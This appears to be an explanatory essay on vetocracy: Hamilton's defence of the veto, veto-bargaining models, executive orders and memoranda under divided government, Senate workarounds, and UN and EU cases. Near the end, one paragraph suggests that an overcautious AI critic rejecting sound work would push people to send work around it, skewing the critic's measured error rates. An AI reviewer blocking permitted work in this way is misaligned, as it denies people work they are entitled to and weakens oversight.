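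Smaller cases show more clearly how a veto works. In *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, Rinehart (2024) describes a man who gave up on opening a dessert shop in San Francisco after 22 months because the owners of an ice-cream shop half a block away had forced his plan into public review. In Redwood City, a lawyer used California's environmental law to halt 20 affordable homes, partly because of the view from his own house. Rinehart distinguishes these cases from ordinary red tape. A building standard applies to every builder, but these projects were held up because particular people chose to object.

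Critics of *Abundance* doubt that vetoes explain as much as Klein and Thompson think. Revolving Door Project's *Key Quotations from Critical Reviews of Abundance* (2025) quotes a reviewer who points out that poorer city residents were losing their homes long before most of the rules existed. The rules cannot have caused that earlier displacement, though they may still add to the cost of housing now. American Affairs complains that the book leaves out obstacles to building that do not fit its framework. Individual stories also cannot show how often opponents sue over infrastructure.

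### How could anyone measure vetocracy?

The most direct measure would be the share of good proposals that opponents block. Calculating it would require a count of all good proposals, including those that went ahead without trouble, which a list of failures leaves out. Fifteen stalled projects might be 15 out of 20 or 15 out of 2,000. Rinehart presents San Francisco as an example of the "worst excesses", so it cannot be treated as typical of American cities. Several of his projects, including a large hospital, also went ahead in the end, so they are evidence of delay.

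Fukuyama says the Forest Service is typical and cites specialists who have documented a decline in the quality of American government over more than a generation. But poor performance can have other causes, such as low pay or bad management, so the decline alone does not show that vetoes are to blame.

Counting veto points is easier than comparing the time and cost of similar projects in different countries, but the count can mislead because a player who wants roughly what the others want adds no obstacle. Comparing projects would be more informative, though a researcher would still have to separate the effect of objections from the effects of wages, land prices and engineering, and ask whether the slower project was also better.

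Counting the constraints on a government cannot show whether it has too many. Fukuyama himself thinks that officials perform badly with either too much freedom or too little, which Stanford CDDRL's *Rethinking Bureaucracy* describes as an upside-down U. Government may also be too constrained in some areas but not in others. He calls vetocracy "only half the story", because Congress gives the military, the intelligence agencies and the central bank wide powers to act quickly with little supervision.

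Any measure also needs a baseline. Fukuyama compares the United States with the *Westminster system*, in which one chamber of parliament has nearly all the power, but he admits that its pure form no longer exists, even in Britain. In The Dish's *What Broke The Government?* (2013), the writer Andrew Sprung asked whether other rich democracies were coping better with inequality and slow growth. Fukuyama can point to Sweden and Finland, which adjusted their taxes and welfare spending after a crisis in the 1990s. But he concedes that unstable coalitions have often blocked decisions in Italy and that the European Union has added many veto points.

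The choice of baseline can also reflect a political preference. National Review notes his complaint that the United States was the only rich democracy without universal health insurance. That gap counts as a failure of government only if universal insurance is desirable.

He says the country was also polarised and indecisive in the nineteenth century, when it could not settle whether to extend slavery to new territories. The decay he describes is therefore a decline from the mid-twentieth century, when the parties overlapped unusually widely.

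### Is polarisation the real cause?

The separation of powers is more than two centuries old, so it cannot by itself explain a recent change. Even if polarisation explains the whole change, Fukuyama still faults the political system. He wrote in 2013 that "polarization happens". It had happened before, and once led to civil war. He thinks a good political system should reduce such conflict and still reach decisions, while the American one gives each side the means to stop the other.

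This answer fits Tsebelis's theory, in which the same vetoes block more as their holders disagree more. Neither the institutions nor polarisation is enough alone to cause gridlock, so it makes more sense to ask which would be easier to change than which is the real cause. Fukuyama thinks Americans revere their Constitution too much to replace it with a parliamentary system, and he offers no easy way to reduce polarisation either.

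Polarisation explains much less outside Congress. The ice-cream shop's owners were trying to keep out a competitor, and many disputes over new housing have nothing to do with the two parties. Americans have added many of the rules used in these disputes since the 1960s. "Vetocracy" thus covers two problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. In Congress, old checks have become more obstructive because the parties have moved apart, while cities and agencies have more checks than before.

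Heller objects in *The Check and Balances Are Working as Intended* that the system is not malfunctioning. Fukuyama agrees that the founders meant to restrain the government, but doubts that their design suits a modern economy. He came to view the checks more favourably under Donald Trump. According to The American Interest's summary of a later essay, he argued that they had restrained some of the president's worst instincts, but that vetocracy would still cause other problems in the long run.

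He has since suggested that the two dangers are connected. He told GZERO Media that people become more willing to accept authoritarian government when legal constraints prevent anything from being built. If so, vetoes restrain a would-be strongman but also add to his support. His most recent proposal is to remove many of the veto points that private groups and public bodies have acquired, give officials more authority, and find new ways to hold them accountable. He does not say which vetoes should go. The same right to sue can allow a court to delay a railway or stop an unlawful presidential order, so removing one power without weakening the other would take careful drafting.

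## The case that vetoes are worth the delay

Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. He accepted that the veto would sometimes stop a good law, but thought that stopping bad ones would "amply" make up for the loss.

In Federalist No. 73, Hamilton argued that the veto's main purpose was to let presidents defend their office against a Congress that might strip it of power. Its second purpose was to stop bad laws passed through haste, carelessness or design. A veto can do this even if the president is no wiser than Congress, because Congress sometimes makes mistakes and a president in a different position is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

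### What Hamilton has to assume

Whether a veto is worth having depends on how many good and bad bills Congress passes, how much good or harm each would do, and how well the president tells them apart. Suppose 80 of every 100 bills are good, and a bad bill does as much harm as a good one does good. The veto is then worth having only if it is more than four times as likely to stop a bad bill as a good one. If a bad bill does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the veto only has to be more likely to stop a bad bill than a good one.

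Hamilton expected a favourable mix because he thought American legislatures changed their laws far too often, which he called the greatest blemish on their governments. If changing the law is itself a burden, because people must keep adjusting to new rules, then some bills that improve on the old law are still not worth passing. Someone who thinks, as Fukuyama does, that Congress passes too few of the laws the country needs would expect the opposite mix.

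His point about different positions works well for careless mistakes, which a second reader often catches. But a president who objects to whatever the other party sends him is also in a different position from Congress, and his objections are a poor guide to a bill's quality.

Hamilton's evidence came from New York, where the governor shared a veto with the state's senior judges. He reports that they used it freely, often with success, and that the veto won over some of its fiercest opponents. His report is an advocate's impression, and he gives no count of the good and bad bills they stopped.

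Hamilton expected presidents to use the veto too little. Even the king of Great Britain, who had far more influence, had not refused a bill for a long time, and preferred to kill measures before they reached him. This is partly why Hamilton favoured a veto that Congress could override. A president might be afraid to defeat a bill alone, but would be more willing to return it if his objection stood only when enough legislators agreed with him, so a weaker veto could be more effective. Hamilton also expected the veto to have a "silent" effect, because legislators would give up bad schemes they thought the president would block.

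### How a veto changes a bill

Modern research on the presidential veto has paid a lot of attention to how it shapes policy without being used. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, begin with a model in which Congress knows exactly what the president will accept. Congress makes the kind of take-it-or-leave-it offer that Romer and Rosenthal described, and the president never vetoes anything, but his power still moves policy towards him. The rarity of vetoes is therefore no evidence that the power is weak.

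Presidential vetoes are rare. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counts 434 between 1945 and 1992, or about 2% of the bills that Congress passed. Most concerned trivial matters, such as a bill for the relief of one child's guardian that Harry Truman vetoed in 1947. But a week earlier, in June, he had vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the century's most important labour laws, and among very important bills passed under divided government, the veto rate was as high as 20%. George W. Bush and Barack Obama vetoed only 12 bills each, according to Stuessy (2020), in *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations*.

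One explanation for why presidents veto bills is that Congress misjudges what they will accept. In an example from Cameron and McCarty, existing policy is at 0 and Congress wants 1. The president is either a moderate with an ideal of 0.6 or more extreme with an ideal of 0.25. The moderate would sign a bill at 1 because it is closer to his ideal than 0 is. The extreme president would sign nothing above 0.5. If Congress has only one chance, it can offer 0.5, which either president would sign, or gamble on 1. The gamble is better for Congress if it thinks the president is less than 50% likely to be extreme.

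If Congress might get a second chance, it can open with 1 and offer 0.5 after a veto, though a vetoed bill may never return. If the risk of that is 60%, Congress will open with 1 even when it thinks the president is up to 62.5% likely to be extreme. It therefore takes gambles that it would not take with a single offer.

A second chance also gives the moderate president a reason to bluff. He prefers 1 to the existing policy, but he likes 0.5 even more. If Congress would take a veto as a sign that he is extreme, he gains by vetoing the bill whenever the risk of losing it is below 60%. A president may therefore block a bill that he considers an improvement, and sometimes the bill never comes back. Hamilton did not account for such vetoes when he compared good and bad laws.

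Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo that if each side already knows what the other wants, Congress makes the same offer every time, so repeated offers change nothing. In this model, a veto wins a concession because Congress learns something from it.

### What the record of concessions shows

Cameron tested whether vetoed bills come back closer to the president's position. The existing law is the same for a vetoed bill and its successor, so he could compare the ideological dividing line between supporters and opponents in the two votes. He found that the line commonly moved towards the president, apparently by a substantial amount. Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again, according to Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of anonymous student notes whose host does not vouch for them.

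Veto threats have similar effects. In *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, Hassell and Kernell (2016) studied hundreds of *riders*, unrelated provisions that Congress attaches to spending bills because presidents find those bills hard to veto. They found that veto threats between 1985 and 2008 brought the final legislation closer to what the president wanted.

The 80% figure covers only bills that came back after a veto. Minor bills usually don't, because Congress has too little time for debate to spend more of it on them. Many bills threatened with a veto also fail before they reach the president. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* covers 844 threatened bills of the kind that set up or continue government programmes, and over three quarters failed. But 58% of unthreatened bills that pass their first chamber also fail, and presidents presumably threaten the more contentious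 bills, so the threats probably account for only some of the difference.

Concessions to the president also do not necessarily improve a law. Fukuyama complained that supporters of the 2010 health-care law had to buy off the groups that could have stopped it. Cameron treats the veto's overall effect on legislation as an open question, including whether it makes an extreme Congress moderate its bills and whether it restrains *pork*, meaning spending on local projects that help members win re-election. In McCarty's model, a president with supporters of his own may reduce pork a little, but is more likely to redirect it to them. Every president has had a veto, so researchers cannot compare presidents with and without one. Cameron suggests that comparing the American states might help.

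The defence of vetoes depends partly on the question in the title of König and Junge's 2010 paper, *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* If vetoes are rare because proposers have already met the holders' objections, they may block few good proposals. But proposers may also have dropped good ideas because they expected a veto, and a count of vetoes would miss those.

Vetoes can also make a president less popular. Cameron cites a study by Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty of presidential approval from 1956 to 1992, which found that major vetoes under divided government lowered a president's approval, while minor vetoes and vetoes under unified government did not. That gives presidents a reason to hold back even when a bill is bad, as Hamilton feared.

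### Policies that people can rely on

A veto can be useful even when there is no proposal to block. Suppose a government promises low taxes to a firm that is deciding whether to build a factory. Once the factory is built, the firm cannot easily move it, and the government is tempted to raise the tax. A firm that foresees this will not build. But if the increase would need the consent of a second body that is sure to refuse, the firm can believe the promise. The second body must want to keep the tax low, because its veto would not reassure the firm if it also wanted the extra money.

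Economists call this the problem of *credibility*. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) explains that the same policy can have different effects depending on whether people expect it to last. Henisz's finding that growth is higher in countries where policy is hard to change fits this argument. But Tommasi and colleagues also note his warning that such constraints can lock in bad policies and keep governments from responding to shocks. Tsebelis writes that a high level of commitment is another way of saying "inability for political response".

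### Can a government be both steady and flexible?

Tommasi and colleagues doubt that governments have to choose between credible policies and adaptable ones. They observe that Chile's policies are more credible than Argentina's, and that Chile also seems better at adjusting its policies when circumstances change.

Part of the disagreement is over what "stable" means. Tsebelis calls policy stable if it is hard to change for any reason. Tommasi and colleagues call it stable if it changes only in response to economic shocks, and adaptable if it responds well to those shocks. A budget that changes in every recession and at no other time is stable by their definition but not by his. They also claim that adding veto players can make policy easier to adjust, which he would dispute.

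In two models, vetoes can make it easier to respond to a shock. In one, three players have different aims, and two of them make policy in each of two periods. Those in charge now may be left out next time, so they may fix their policy in a form that nobody can change later, such as a constitutional clause. This protects them from their rivals but prevents everyone from responding to a shock. If all three players have a veto in both periods, none of them fears being left out, so they have no reason to make policy unchangeable.

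In the other model, parties deal with each other indefinitely. In each period, some of them must agree on how to divide a budget, and one of these makes the proposal. The money does the most good in whichever sector has just had a shock, and every party gains something when it goes there. But the proposer gains more in the short run by keeping most of the money. If every proposer does this, spending depends on who is proposing, so it is neither stable nor adaptable.

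The parties can avoid this outcome if they all expect one grab to end cooperation for good. A proposer who wants to grab the money must then pay the other veto players enough to make up for what they will lose later, and the more of them there are, the less is left over. Cooperation can last if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − α)/α × *N*/(*N* − 1) × 1/*v*

Here δ is how much a party values a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now, α is each party's gain, as a share of the budget, when the budget goes to the right sector, *N* is the number of parties, and *v* is the number that must agree. With five parties and an α of 0.5, a party that decides alone will cooperate only if δ is at least 0.56. If three parties must agree, a δ of 0.29 is enough.

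This shows that more vetoes can help, but not that they usually will. The parties may still end up grabbing what they can for themselves, no matter how many vetoes there are. The model also assumes that every party gets nothing if they fail to agree, so none of them benefits from keeping the existing policy. Fukuyama's examples are mostly about groups that do benefit, such as congressional committees that want to keep their jurisdiction. Tommasi and colleagues left for later work a version in which each period's policy becomes the next period's status quo.

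They also looked for the supposed trade-off in data from around the world. They measured adaptability mainly with expert ratings, such as how well a government responds to economic problems, and used Henisz's index of political constraints as one measure of veto players. More constrained governments scored higher on adaptability. In a regression covering 132 countries that controlled for income, region and legal tradition, the coefficient was 0.82 (standard error 0.23). Without the controls it was 1.53, so much of the raw relationship seems to reflect other differences between the countries.

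Experts may give high marks on everything to countries that are doing well, so Tommasi and colleagues also used a less subjective measure. They looked at how far governments spend more in booms and cut back in recessions, when they should usually do the opposite. More constrained governments did this less, but the relationship disappeared after similar controls. These results don't support the view that vetoes make governments rigid, but they are only weak evidence that vetoes make governments more flexible, especially since countries partly choose their own vetoes.

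The same question arises about *consensus democracies*, in which proportional representation usually produces coalition governments. Counting every coalition party as a veto player may overstate how rigid these governments are. The political scientist Anthony McGann has argued that it does, because many of these democracies pass laws by simple majority and a majority can replace an obstructive partner with another party. Johannes Lindvall, whose work Tommasi and colleagues discuss, reached a related conclusion from employment policy in four European democracies. He argues that a coalition's capacity for reform depends on whether its parties can commit themselves to a package of policies, rather than on their number.

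### When the defence fails

Vetoes protect bad existing policies as firmly as good ones, including policies that no legislature approved. Cameron's example is waterboarding, an interrogation method widely regarded as torture, which the CIA used at President Bush's direction. Congress passed a bill to forbid it in 2008, but Bush vetoed it and Congress failed to override him. Hamilton wanted the veto to stop harmful changes, but here the president had made the change himself, and the veto kept Congress from reversing it.

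Delay does the most damage when things get worse while policy stays the same. The Forest Service's habit of putting out every fire became more dangerous as dry brush built up. As a hypothetical example, if a reform is worth 10 today and loses 2 for each year it waits, an objection that improves it by 3 is worth a delay of up to 18 months.

As in the tax example, veto players can become more willing to concede as the status quo worsens, but only if it hurts them. If homeowners can block new housing and rising rents hurt only people who do not own homes, the homeowners are under no more pressure to agree after ten years than they were at the start.

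The bargaining defence also assumes that both sides want a deal. In what Cameron calls a *blame-game veto*, the party that controls Congress sends the president a popular bill because it expects him to veto it and wants voters to see him do so. Conceding enough for him to sign would defeat the purpose. The usual example is George H. W. Bush's veto of family leave, which also illustrates gridlock in Krehbiel's model.

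Blame-game vetoes are most common under divided government when the parties are far apart. Cameron expects important bills to return with concessions under the same conditions, so it matters which kind of veto is more frequent. If vetoes come from misjudgement, they should surprise people. According to Cameron and McCarty, John Gilmour found that newspaper coverage had predicted most vetoes. Congress probably learned little from a veto that the newspapers had already predicted. The evidence of concessions still stands, since a threat can change a bill before it passes, but Gilmour's finding suggests that many vetoes were not part of a search for agreement.

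Sometimes the objector benefits from delay, as when an opponent of a building project sues hoping that its funding will run out. No amendment would satisfy an opponent who wants the project abandoned, so the time spent on the objection is unlikely to improve the project.

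## The case that blocked decisions move elsewhere

People whose proposal is vetoed usually still want it, and they may find someone who can act without the blocker's consent. When a Sejm broke up without approving taxes, the king asked the regional assemblies for them. When Congress deadlocks, the president may issue an order, or an agency may reinterpret an old law.

The position is that blocked decisions move elsewhere and face fewer checks there. The first claim can be true without the second. When Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances, for example, the same measures went to parliament, where the procedure is more public.

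### How deadlock frees courts and agencies

Tsebelis bases his version of the claim on the order of events. A legislature passes a law, a court or agency decides what it means in practice, and the legislature can pass a new law if it dislikes the result. But a new law needs the consent of every veto player, so the court or agency is safe from reversal if the veto players cannot agree on a replacement for its interpretation.

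Suppose the three players, whose ideal tax levels are 2, 5 and 9, have passed a loosely worded law meant to set the tax at 4. A court that prefers 8 reads the law to mean 8. The players at 2 and 5 want the old level back, but the player at 9 refuses, so the ruling stands. The legislature could not have moved the tax from 4 to 8 itself, because the player at 2 would have blocked it.

The court can set the tax anywhere from 2 to 9 without being overruled by the players. If it wants 11 and rules for 11, all three players will prefer something lower, and the player at 9 will accept anything down to 7. If the player at 2 makes the offer, the tax ends up at 7. The court does better to rule for 9, which the players cannot agree to change.

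Removing the veto of the player at either end leaves the court less room. If only the player at 5 has a veto, the court has no room, because that player can restore 5 after any ruling.

The argument applies only to rulings on what a statute means. If a court strikes down a law as unconstitutional, the legislature cannot reverse the ruling with an ordinary law, however united it is. Tsebelis treats such a court as another veto player. In France, as power passed between left and right, parliamentary majorities copied the constitutional court's exact wording into some laws so that the court would not strike them down.

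His best-known examples of judges settling questions that politicians had left unresolved are the US Supreme Court's rulings on school segregation and abortion. These do not illustrate the argument well, because they rested on the Constitution and even a united Congress could not have reversed them by statute.

The comparative studies he cites are more useful. Nicos Alivizatos found that judges were most active in countries with many veto players. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the European Court of Justice became less active after governments adopted qualified majority voting, which made its rulings easier to reverse. This last study is helpful because it follows one court over time, though the court may also have become less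 active because it had fewer big questions left to settle.

In *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, Tsebelis (2005) later used the argument to compare voting rules for an EU of 25 countries. He calculated that 3.6% of all possible groups of member states could pass a decision under the rules in force, 22.5% under a proposed constitution, and 10.1% under the compromise governments reached in 2004. He expected a rule that made decisions easier to pass to shift influence from judges and officials to the political process. He admits that the percentages don't account for which countries tend to agree, so a small share of possible groups could still produce many decisions.

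Legislators can try to control an agency by writing detailed laws. Some scholars expect governments with many veto players to do this, because each player wants to protect its bargain from the next government. Others expect agencies in those countries to have more freedom. Tsebelis thinks both can happen, because detailed instructions also need every veto player's consent. Players who agree on how an agency should work can bind it tightly, but players who disagree may pass a vague law that leaves the agency to decide. The overregulated agencies Fukuyama describes can therefore exist alongside agencies with a great deal of freedom.

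### How far a president can go alone

An American president can issue an order and then veto any bill that would reverse it. In the earlier example with 100 senators, the president was at position 20 and a filibuster kept policy at 58. But if the president has the legal power to change the policy by order, he can move it to 34. Congress would need the votes of senators 34 to 100 to override his veto and move it back, and senator 34 prefers the policy where it is.

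If the president went to 20, senator 34 would join the other side, and Congress could move policy back as far as 48. So the president does best to stop at 34. Congress will rarely overturn the orders of a president who reasons this way, but that does not mean it approves of them.

An order also needs a basis in the Constitution or an existing statute, and a court can strike it down if it exceeds that authority. If existing law lets the president move policy only 10 places, he can get it from 58 to 48. Congress can also refuse to fund the policy, hold up his appointments or investigate his officials.

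When Congress opposes them, presidents have more to gain from acting alone but also face a greater risk of retaliation, so it is unclear whether they will issue more orders. Political scientists call the prediction that they will issue more the *evasion hypothesis*. In *Power without Persuasion*, Howell (2003) stresses the opposite pressure, arguing that presidents anticipate how Congress and the courts will respond and rarely issue an order they know someone will reverse.

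### Do presidents issue more orders when Congress opposes them?

Most studies of executive orders issued since 1945 have found the opposite. Howell looked at orders important enough for the media to report or for Congress or the courts to mention, and found that presidents issued fewer of them under divided government.

Chiou and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Elusive Search for Presidential Power*, similarly concluded from orders issued between 1947 and 2002 that executive orders offer little escape from gridlock. They combined many ratings of each order's importance into a single score, then compared the number of important orders with the predictions of three models. The models differed in whether the main limit on the president came from the courts, from Congress as a legislature, or from its majority party. The majority-party model fit best. If it is right, presidents mostly issue orders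 that the majority party can accept, because the party could otherwise make trouble over budgets and appointments.

Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, counted all non-ceremonial executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Before 1945, presidents issued 55% more orders a year under divided government than under unified government, but from 1945 on they issued 10% fewer.

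Bolton and Thrower attribute the reversal to Congress's growing ability to watch the president. In 1914 the committees of both chambers had little more than 300 staff in total, compared with over 3,000 a century later. Without enough experts, Congress struggled to write laws that limited the president's discretion or to check how he used it. The evidence for the increase before 1945 is much stronger than for the later decrease, which is no longer statistically significant if the modern period starts in 1946 instead of 1945.

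### Orders by another name

Presidents may be acting alone just as often even when they issue fewer executive orders. The Federal Register Act of 1935 requires the government to publish executive orders and proclamations, but not presidential memoranda, which can have the same legal effect. A president who expects opposition from Congress can therefore put the same policy in a memorandum, which fewer people will notice.

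In *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, Kaufman and Rogowski tested whether presidents use different kinds of directives under divided government, using 33,921 directives from 1946 to 2020. Executive orders and proclamations made up 67% of directives under unified government but only 52% under divided government. The difference shrank to between 4 and 7 percentage points when they looked only at significant directives and allowed for differences between presidents. Minor directives showed no such difference, as one would expect if presidents were trying to avoid a fight with Congress.

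They then counted significant directives of every kind. Under divided government, executive orders were slightly less common, though the difference could easily be chance. Memoranda and other less visible directives were about 48% more common, and the total was about 25% higher. One of Barack Obama's best-known unilateral policies, which shielded from deportation many immigrants brought to the country as children, took effect through a Department of Homeland Security memorandum, so counting only executive orders would miss it.

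This is good evidence that some decisions move out of sight when Congress is hostile, but the size of the effect is less certain. Kaufman and Rogowski used software to classify directives as significant. It was trained mostly on the wording of executive orders that others had already rated, so it may be less accurate for memoranda. The year 2020 also had 309 significant directives, compared with an average of 80. The overall pattern remains when that year is excluded, but the estimate is less precise. Kaufman and Rogowski do not claim that divided government caused the increase, only that the two are associated.

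Presidents can also object to part of a law when they sign it by issuing a *signing statement* that explains how they interpret the law. *Signing Statements, Gridlock, and Presidential Strategy* found that gridlock was associated with fewer substantive statements under unified government than under divided government. That fits the idea that presidents choose their tools according to who controls Congress.

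### What a count of orders leaves out

Many presidential orders do not bypass Congress. *The Dual Executive* distinguishes presidents who pursue their own agenda from presidents who act as administrators in support of Congress. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) points out that orders carrying out new laws are probably more common under unified government, which could hide an increase in orders that get around Congress.

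Suppose that in a year of unified government, a president issues 40 orders to carry out laws and 10 to bypass Congress. In a year of divided government, he issues 20 of each. The total falls from 50 to 40, even though he bypasses Congress twice as often.

Recent totals are equally hard to interpret. Donald Trump signed 220 executive orders in his first term and Joe Biden signed 162. In 2025 alone, Trump signed about 225. His party controlled both chambers of Congress that year, so divided government cannot explain the increase. The Democratic minority in the Senate could still filibuster most bills, so some of the orders may have replaced blocked legislation. But Trump may have preferred an order even where Congress would have passed a bill.

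State governors are a clearer test, because legislatures differ much more in their power to resist them. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, studied 15,762 policy orders from all 50 states between 1993 and 2013. On average, governors issued about as many orders under divided government as under unified government, but the effect depended on whether the legislature could override a veto. Governors issued 10% more orders when a hostile legislature lacked the votes to override and 51% fewer when it had them.

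Polarisation had a similar effect. Governors facing highly polarised legislatures, where a majority has trouble winning over members of the other party, issued about 21% more orders under divided government than under unified government. Those facing the least polarised legislatures issued fewer under divided government.

These results closely match Tsebelis's reasoning, since they suggest that an executive goes around a legislature that cannot respond but holds back when it can. The 51% figure rests on relatively few cases, because governors faced a hostile, veto-proof legislature in only about a tenth of the state-years. The study also counts only executive orders, so governors may have replaced some of them with less visible directives.

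### Which checks survive the detour

A president who issues an order instead of seeking a bill avoids a vote in Congress, but courts can still overrule the order. Grossmann, in *Do presidents have the power to act alone?*, notes that courts overruled key policies that Biden adopted this way. The next president can also revoke an order without asking Congress, so the policy may not last. If the president uses a memorandum instead, opponents may take longer to notice that they have something to challenge.

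Congress also has ways around a minority's power to block bills. The Senate limits debate on a *budget reconciliation* bill, so the minority cannot filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it. Republicans used this procedure for their tax cuts in 2017, Democrats for a climate and health-care law in 2022, and Republicans again for a tax and spending law in 2025. Both chambers still had to pass these laws and the president had to sign them.

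Reconciliation also limits a bill to provisions that affect spending or revenue in more than an incidental way. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, concluded that this ruled out a $15 minimum wage, and the Democrats dropped it. The rules also make it difficult to increase deficits beyond the years the budget covers, which is partly why Republicans in 2017 made their cuts to individual income tax expire after 2025. Reconciliation therefore produced a less reliable tax policy than an ordinary law might have, which made it harder for people to plan.

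The Senate can also weaken the filibuster itself. Ending debate on a formal change to its rules takes a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority can overturn the presiding officer's interpretation of a rule and set a new precedent. Democrats did this in 2013, after Republicans had blocked several of Obama's nominees, to let a simple majority end debate on most nominations. Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominees in 2017, and in 2025 they allowed the Senate to confirm dozens of lower-level nominees in a single vote.

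All these nominees still needed a majority, and the 60-vote threshold for most bills remained. But federal judges serve for life, so a minority that has no say over their appointment cannot undo it by winning the next election. The Republicans' use of the filibuster in 2013 also gave the majority a reason to take it away, which suggests that a minority that blocks too often may lose some of its power to block.

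Temporary funding bills still need the same votes as any other bill, so every veto player keeps its power. When Congress cannot agree on a new budget, it often passes a *continuing resolution*, which mostly keeps spending at existing levels. In March 2025 it funded the government this way for the rest of the fiscal year. This avoids a shutdown, but Congress gives up much of its usual review of what each programme needs. It also gives agencies fewer new instructions about how to spend the money, so officials decide more of that themselves.

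At the United Nations, a vetoed decision can move to a larger body with less power. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its substantive decisions. In 1950, after Soviet vetoes over the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted the *Uniting for Peace* resolution. Under this resolution, when a veto stops the Council from acting against a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend action, including the use of force. The Council can call an emergency session of the Assembly by a procedural vote, which permanent members cannot veto.

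When a veto blocks a resolution in the UN Security Council, the matter can move to the General Assembly, where the permanent members have no veto. Important resolutions there need a two-thirds majority and are only recommendations, so a government that objects can ignore them. After Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions on the Suez crisis in 1956, the Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, which entered Egypt with Egypt's consent. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 141 countries voted in the Assembly to demand that it withdraw, but Russia continued the war.

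The European Union avoided a national veto in December 2025. It had frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets under sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months. Hungary or Slovakia could therefore have freed the assets by refusing to renew. The other governments used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, to keep the assets frozen without six-monthly renewals.

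This changed both the voting rule and the outcome if governments failed to agree. Previously, the assets would have been released, but now they stay frozen. Each government lost its veto, though the decision still needed the support of at least 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, and the EU's courts can still review it. Governments could also still resist informally. Belgium, which held most of the assets, feared that it might have to repay Russia if the EU used them to fund a loan to Ukraine. A week later, EU leaders set that plan aside and agreed to borrow €90 billion instead.

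A review step in an AI pipeline could create a similar incentive. If a critic rejects too much sound work, people who need that work will have a reason to send it through a route the critic does not cover. This is an inference from how human institutions behave, not an experimental result. If it happens, the critic's measured error rates could be misleading, because they would cover only the work people still submit.

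### Tracing blocked proposals

The order counts don't show what happened to any particular proposal after it was blocked. Researchers could list blocked proposals, such as every bill that won a majority in the Senate but fell short of 60 votes, and record whether each one later became a law, an executive order, a memorandum, an agency rule, a court ruling or a state law, or disappeared. For those that came back, they would also need to record who reviewed the new version, who could have stopped it and how much it had changed.

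The closest existing work concerns executive orders instead of bills. Kaufman and Rogowski report that Andrew Rudalevige studied 237 executive orders that officials proposed between 1945 and 2001 but presidents never issued. About 18% later appeared as a memorandum or another kind of presidential directive. Some of the rest may have become laws or agency rules, which receive more public scrutiny.

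Researchers would also need a comparison group, because a president might have issued an order on the same subject even if Congress had been free to pass the bill. They could compare bills that narrowly failed to reach 60 votes with similar bills that narrowly succeeded, and see whether more orders and agency rules on the same subject followed the failures.

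## Does divided government pass fewer important laws?

Government is *divided* when one party holds the presidency and another controls at least one chamber of Congress. Binder (2014) reports in *Polarized We Govern?* that government was divided 14% of the time between 1897 and 1954, and two thirds of the time between 1955 and 1990. In the 1960s, the political scientist V. O. Key wrote that divided control rules out energetic government, and many of his colleagues agreed. If they were right, divided government should leave many issues blocked in Congress for presidents, agencies and judges to take over.

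### Mayhew's count

David Mayhew tested this belief in *Divided We Govern* (1991). He compiled a list of laws that were both innovative and consequential in two sweeps. In the first, he took the laws that journalists had treated as major at the time, relying especially on the end-of-year reviews in the New York Times and the Washington Post. In the second, he added laws that policy specialists considered important in later books and articles. The final list had 267 laws passed between 1947 and 1990.

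*The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (Edwards, Barrett and Peake, 1997) lists how many of these laws each two-year Congress passed. Its counts give these averages, with the number of Congresses in brackets.

| Period | Laws per Congress, unified | Laws per Congress, divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–76 | 16.5 (4) | 18.5 (4) |
| All other years | 9.8 (5) | 8.7 (9) |
| 1947–90 as a whole | 12.8 (9) | 11.7 (13) |

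Unified government produced about one more important law every two years than divided government did, but the period made far more difference. Richard Nixon, a Republican, faced Democratic majorities in both chambers, yet two of his Congresses passed 22 important laws each, as many as Lyndon Johnson's most productive Congress. Jimmy Carter's two Congresses passed 12 and 10, although his party controlled both chambers.

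Mayhew gives several reasons for this. Members of Congress want achievements to show voters, whichever party is in charge. American parties were also loose enough in those years for members to form majorities across party lines. Public demand for new laws didn't rise and fall in step with party control, and was especially strong from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s. Krehbiel's gridlock interval offers another reason, since even under unified government, a president whose party lacks 60 Senate seats needs votes from the other party.

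Mayhew's study covered only 22 Congresses, and the number of important laws varied widely among them, so a simple comparison of the averages for unified and divided government has a margin of error of about four and a half laws in either direction. This figure is rough because it treats each Congress as independent of the one before. The data are consistent with party control making no difference, but also with unified government passing five more important laws per Congress. They do rule out the view that divided government can hardly legislate at all.

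In a *Book Review* (1992), the political scientist Steven Smith accepted Mayhew's list of laws as reasonable, but his main complaint was that Mayhew had no baseline. Twelve laws might be a good record for a Congress that faced 15 urgent problems and a poor one for a Congress that faced 40. Mayhew had considered this but decided that nobody could define the agenda well enough to measure it. Smith thought Mayhew had given up too easily, because the end-of-year reviews that listed major laws also listed major bills that had died.

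### Counting the bills that failed

Edwards and colleagues took up that suggestion, arguing that Mayhew was trying to learn about obstruction by studying only laws that had passed.

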